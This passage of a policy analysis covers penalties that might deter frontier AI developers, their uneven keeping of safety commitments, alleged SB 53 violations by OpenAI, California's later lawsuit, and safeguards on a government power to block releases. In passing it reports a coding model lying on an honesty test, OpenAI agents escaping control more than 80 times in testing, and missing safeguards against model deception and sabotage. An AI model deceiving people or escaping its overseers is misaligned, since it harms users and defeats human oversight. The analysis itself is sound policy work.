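Suppose a new model would raise this developer's revenue by 10% while it was on sale, and running the model would cost half of the extra revenue. If the developer ignored a 30-day waiting period, it would take in an extra $411 million and keep about $205 million. The table shows how likely each penalty would have to be to deter the developer, if lawmakers attached that penalty to such a waiting period.

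| Penalty | Total for 30 days | Equivalent revenue | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| US merger penalty, daily | $1.6 million | 17 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting failure, daily | $30 million | 5.3 hours | Too small even if certain |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order, daily | $300 million | 2.2 days | 68% |
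| EU maximum, 3% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 14% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model raises revenue by 10%. If it raised revenue by only 1%, the gain would be about $20 million, and a $30 million fine would deter the developer if the chance of paying it were above 68%. California's $1 million would still be too small. The gain could also be larger than $205 million if customers who switched to the new model during those 30 days stayed for years.

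The chance of a penalty depends on the kind of violation. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model, so an overseer would nearly always detect a failure to give notice. A misleading notice is much harder to detect. If the overseer caught only one in ten misleading notices, the fine would have to exceed $2.05 billion to outweigh the same $205 million gain.

California has no routine way of checking whether developers tell the truth. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 makes whistleblowing easier by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and letting successful whistleblowers recover their legal fees, according to National Law Review. But fines have little effect if they are too small,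 even when they are certain, or if officials never impose them, as with the large fines that sponsors face for missing trial results.

Suspending the model could work better than a fine, because the cost rises with the model's value. A 60-day suspension would cost this developer about $411 million, twice what it gained, and officials would not have to estimate the gain. Making the developer return its $205 million gain would be a weaker penalty, because it would still expect to profit unless it was certain to be caught.

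Money isn't the only deterrent. Developers also risk lawsuits, lost government contracts and the departure of employees who care about safety.

### How well have developers kept their promises?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Their reporting in 2025 was uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a model card until August. No American law required these documents at the time.

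Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, collects later examples. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

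Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model still applied, then said it had also run more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

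Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate legal compliance framework, which Gallagher considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. In February 2026 the company dropped the voluntary policy's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but any rule that lets a developer decide whether its own model is dangerous would create the same pressure.

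SB 53 makes the frameworks binding but sets a low minimum standard for them. Developers must update their published framework within 30 days of a material change, but the change can weaken it. The Midas Project, the source of many of the accusations, campaigns for stricter rules, so it may read the companies' promises unsympathetically. The pattern is still a reason for a law to specify what developers must report instead of letting them decide.

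### The allegations against OpenAI in California

The first public accusation of an SB 53 violation came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the new coding model as "High" risk for hacking because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

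OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An overseer with advance notice could have asked what the wording meant before the launch. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

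In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, two outside critics told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have reached the company's "critical" level for hacking. The company's framework required extra safeguards at that level before development could continue.

A second SB 53 complaint followed in September. To comply with the law, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, promising to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged at least three violations. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, or about 32 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

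*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, which the Hugging Face break-in had made the most pressing danger. OpenAI may have rated the models privately, but the public can't check whether it did.

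California has not publicly announced an SB 53 fine over either complaint. But its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

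Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper monitoring. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

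California Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and cooperated with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at an early stage.

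OpenAI may face larger penalties under the older laws than under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some discretion in counting violations. If a court counted one for each of a million misled users, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and if the state's account of the subpoenas is right, the case also shows how hard it is to get information from a company after the event.

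### Limits on a power to block

A government that can stop a release can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to favor a competitor. The Fable 5 shutdown raised this fear because Commerce gave no detailed public reasons. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval but also calls the current federal system "seemingly arbitrary", since companies have no clear public standard for what makes a model dangerous.

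Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to spot. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that under Trump's June order, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the government's classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on that threshold. A law could require the overseer to publish draft criteria and respond to comments, while keeping the test questions secret.

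If the overseer had to give written reasons for each hold, a judge could check them against the criteria and against how the overseer had treated similar models. The appeal would have to be quick because, at the profit assumed above, each month of delay would cost the developer about $205 million. A developer that won after six months would already have lost about $1.2 billion. A law could require a hearing within days and let the hold lapse if the overseer failed to justify it.

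The opposite danger is that the overseer comes to depend on the companies it supervises. It needs staff who understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked for the leading developers or may want to. OpenAI's proposal would also have CAISI develop its tests with the industry. Khan accepts that the industry's expertise is necessary, but wants the government to make final decisions about the tests and publish its methods. She also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for staff who move between government and industry.

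A law also has to settle what happens when the overseer misses a deadline. Khan suggests a limited extension, whereas OpenAI proposed letting the developer release its model. Funding would help too, and Khan estimates that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects a shortage of specialists to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

Review can also make the public too confident. When Trump signed the June order, critics warned that it offered only "performative reassurances", according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). A developer might advertise that its model had passed a government review when the overseer had run out of time. Securities law guards against a similar misunderstanding by requiring the prospectus for a public share sale to say that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. An AI law could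 require a similar statement for any model that clears review because the overseer didn't object.
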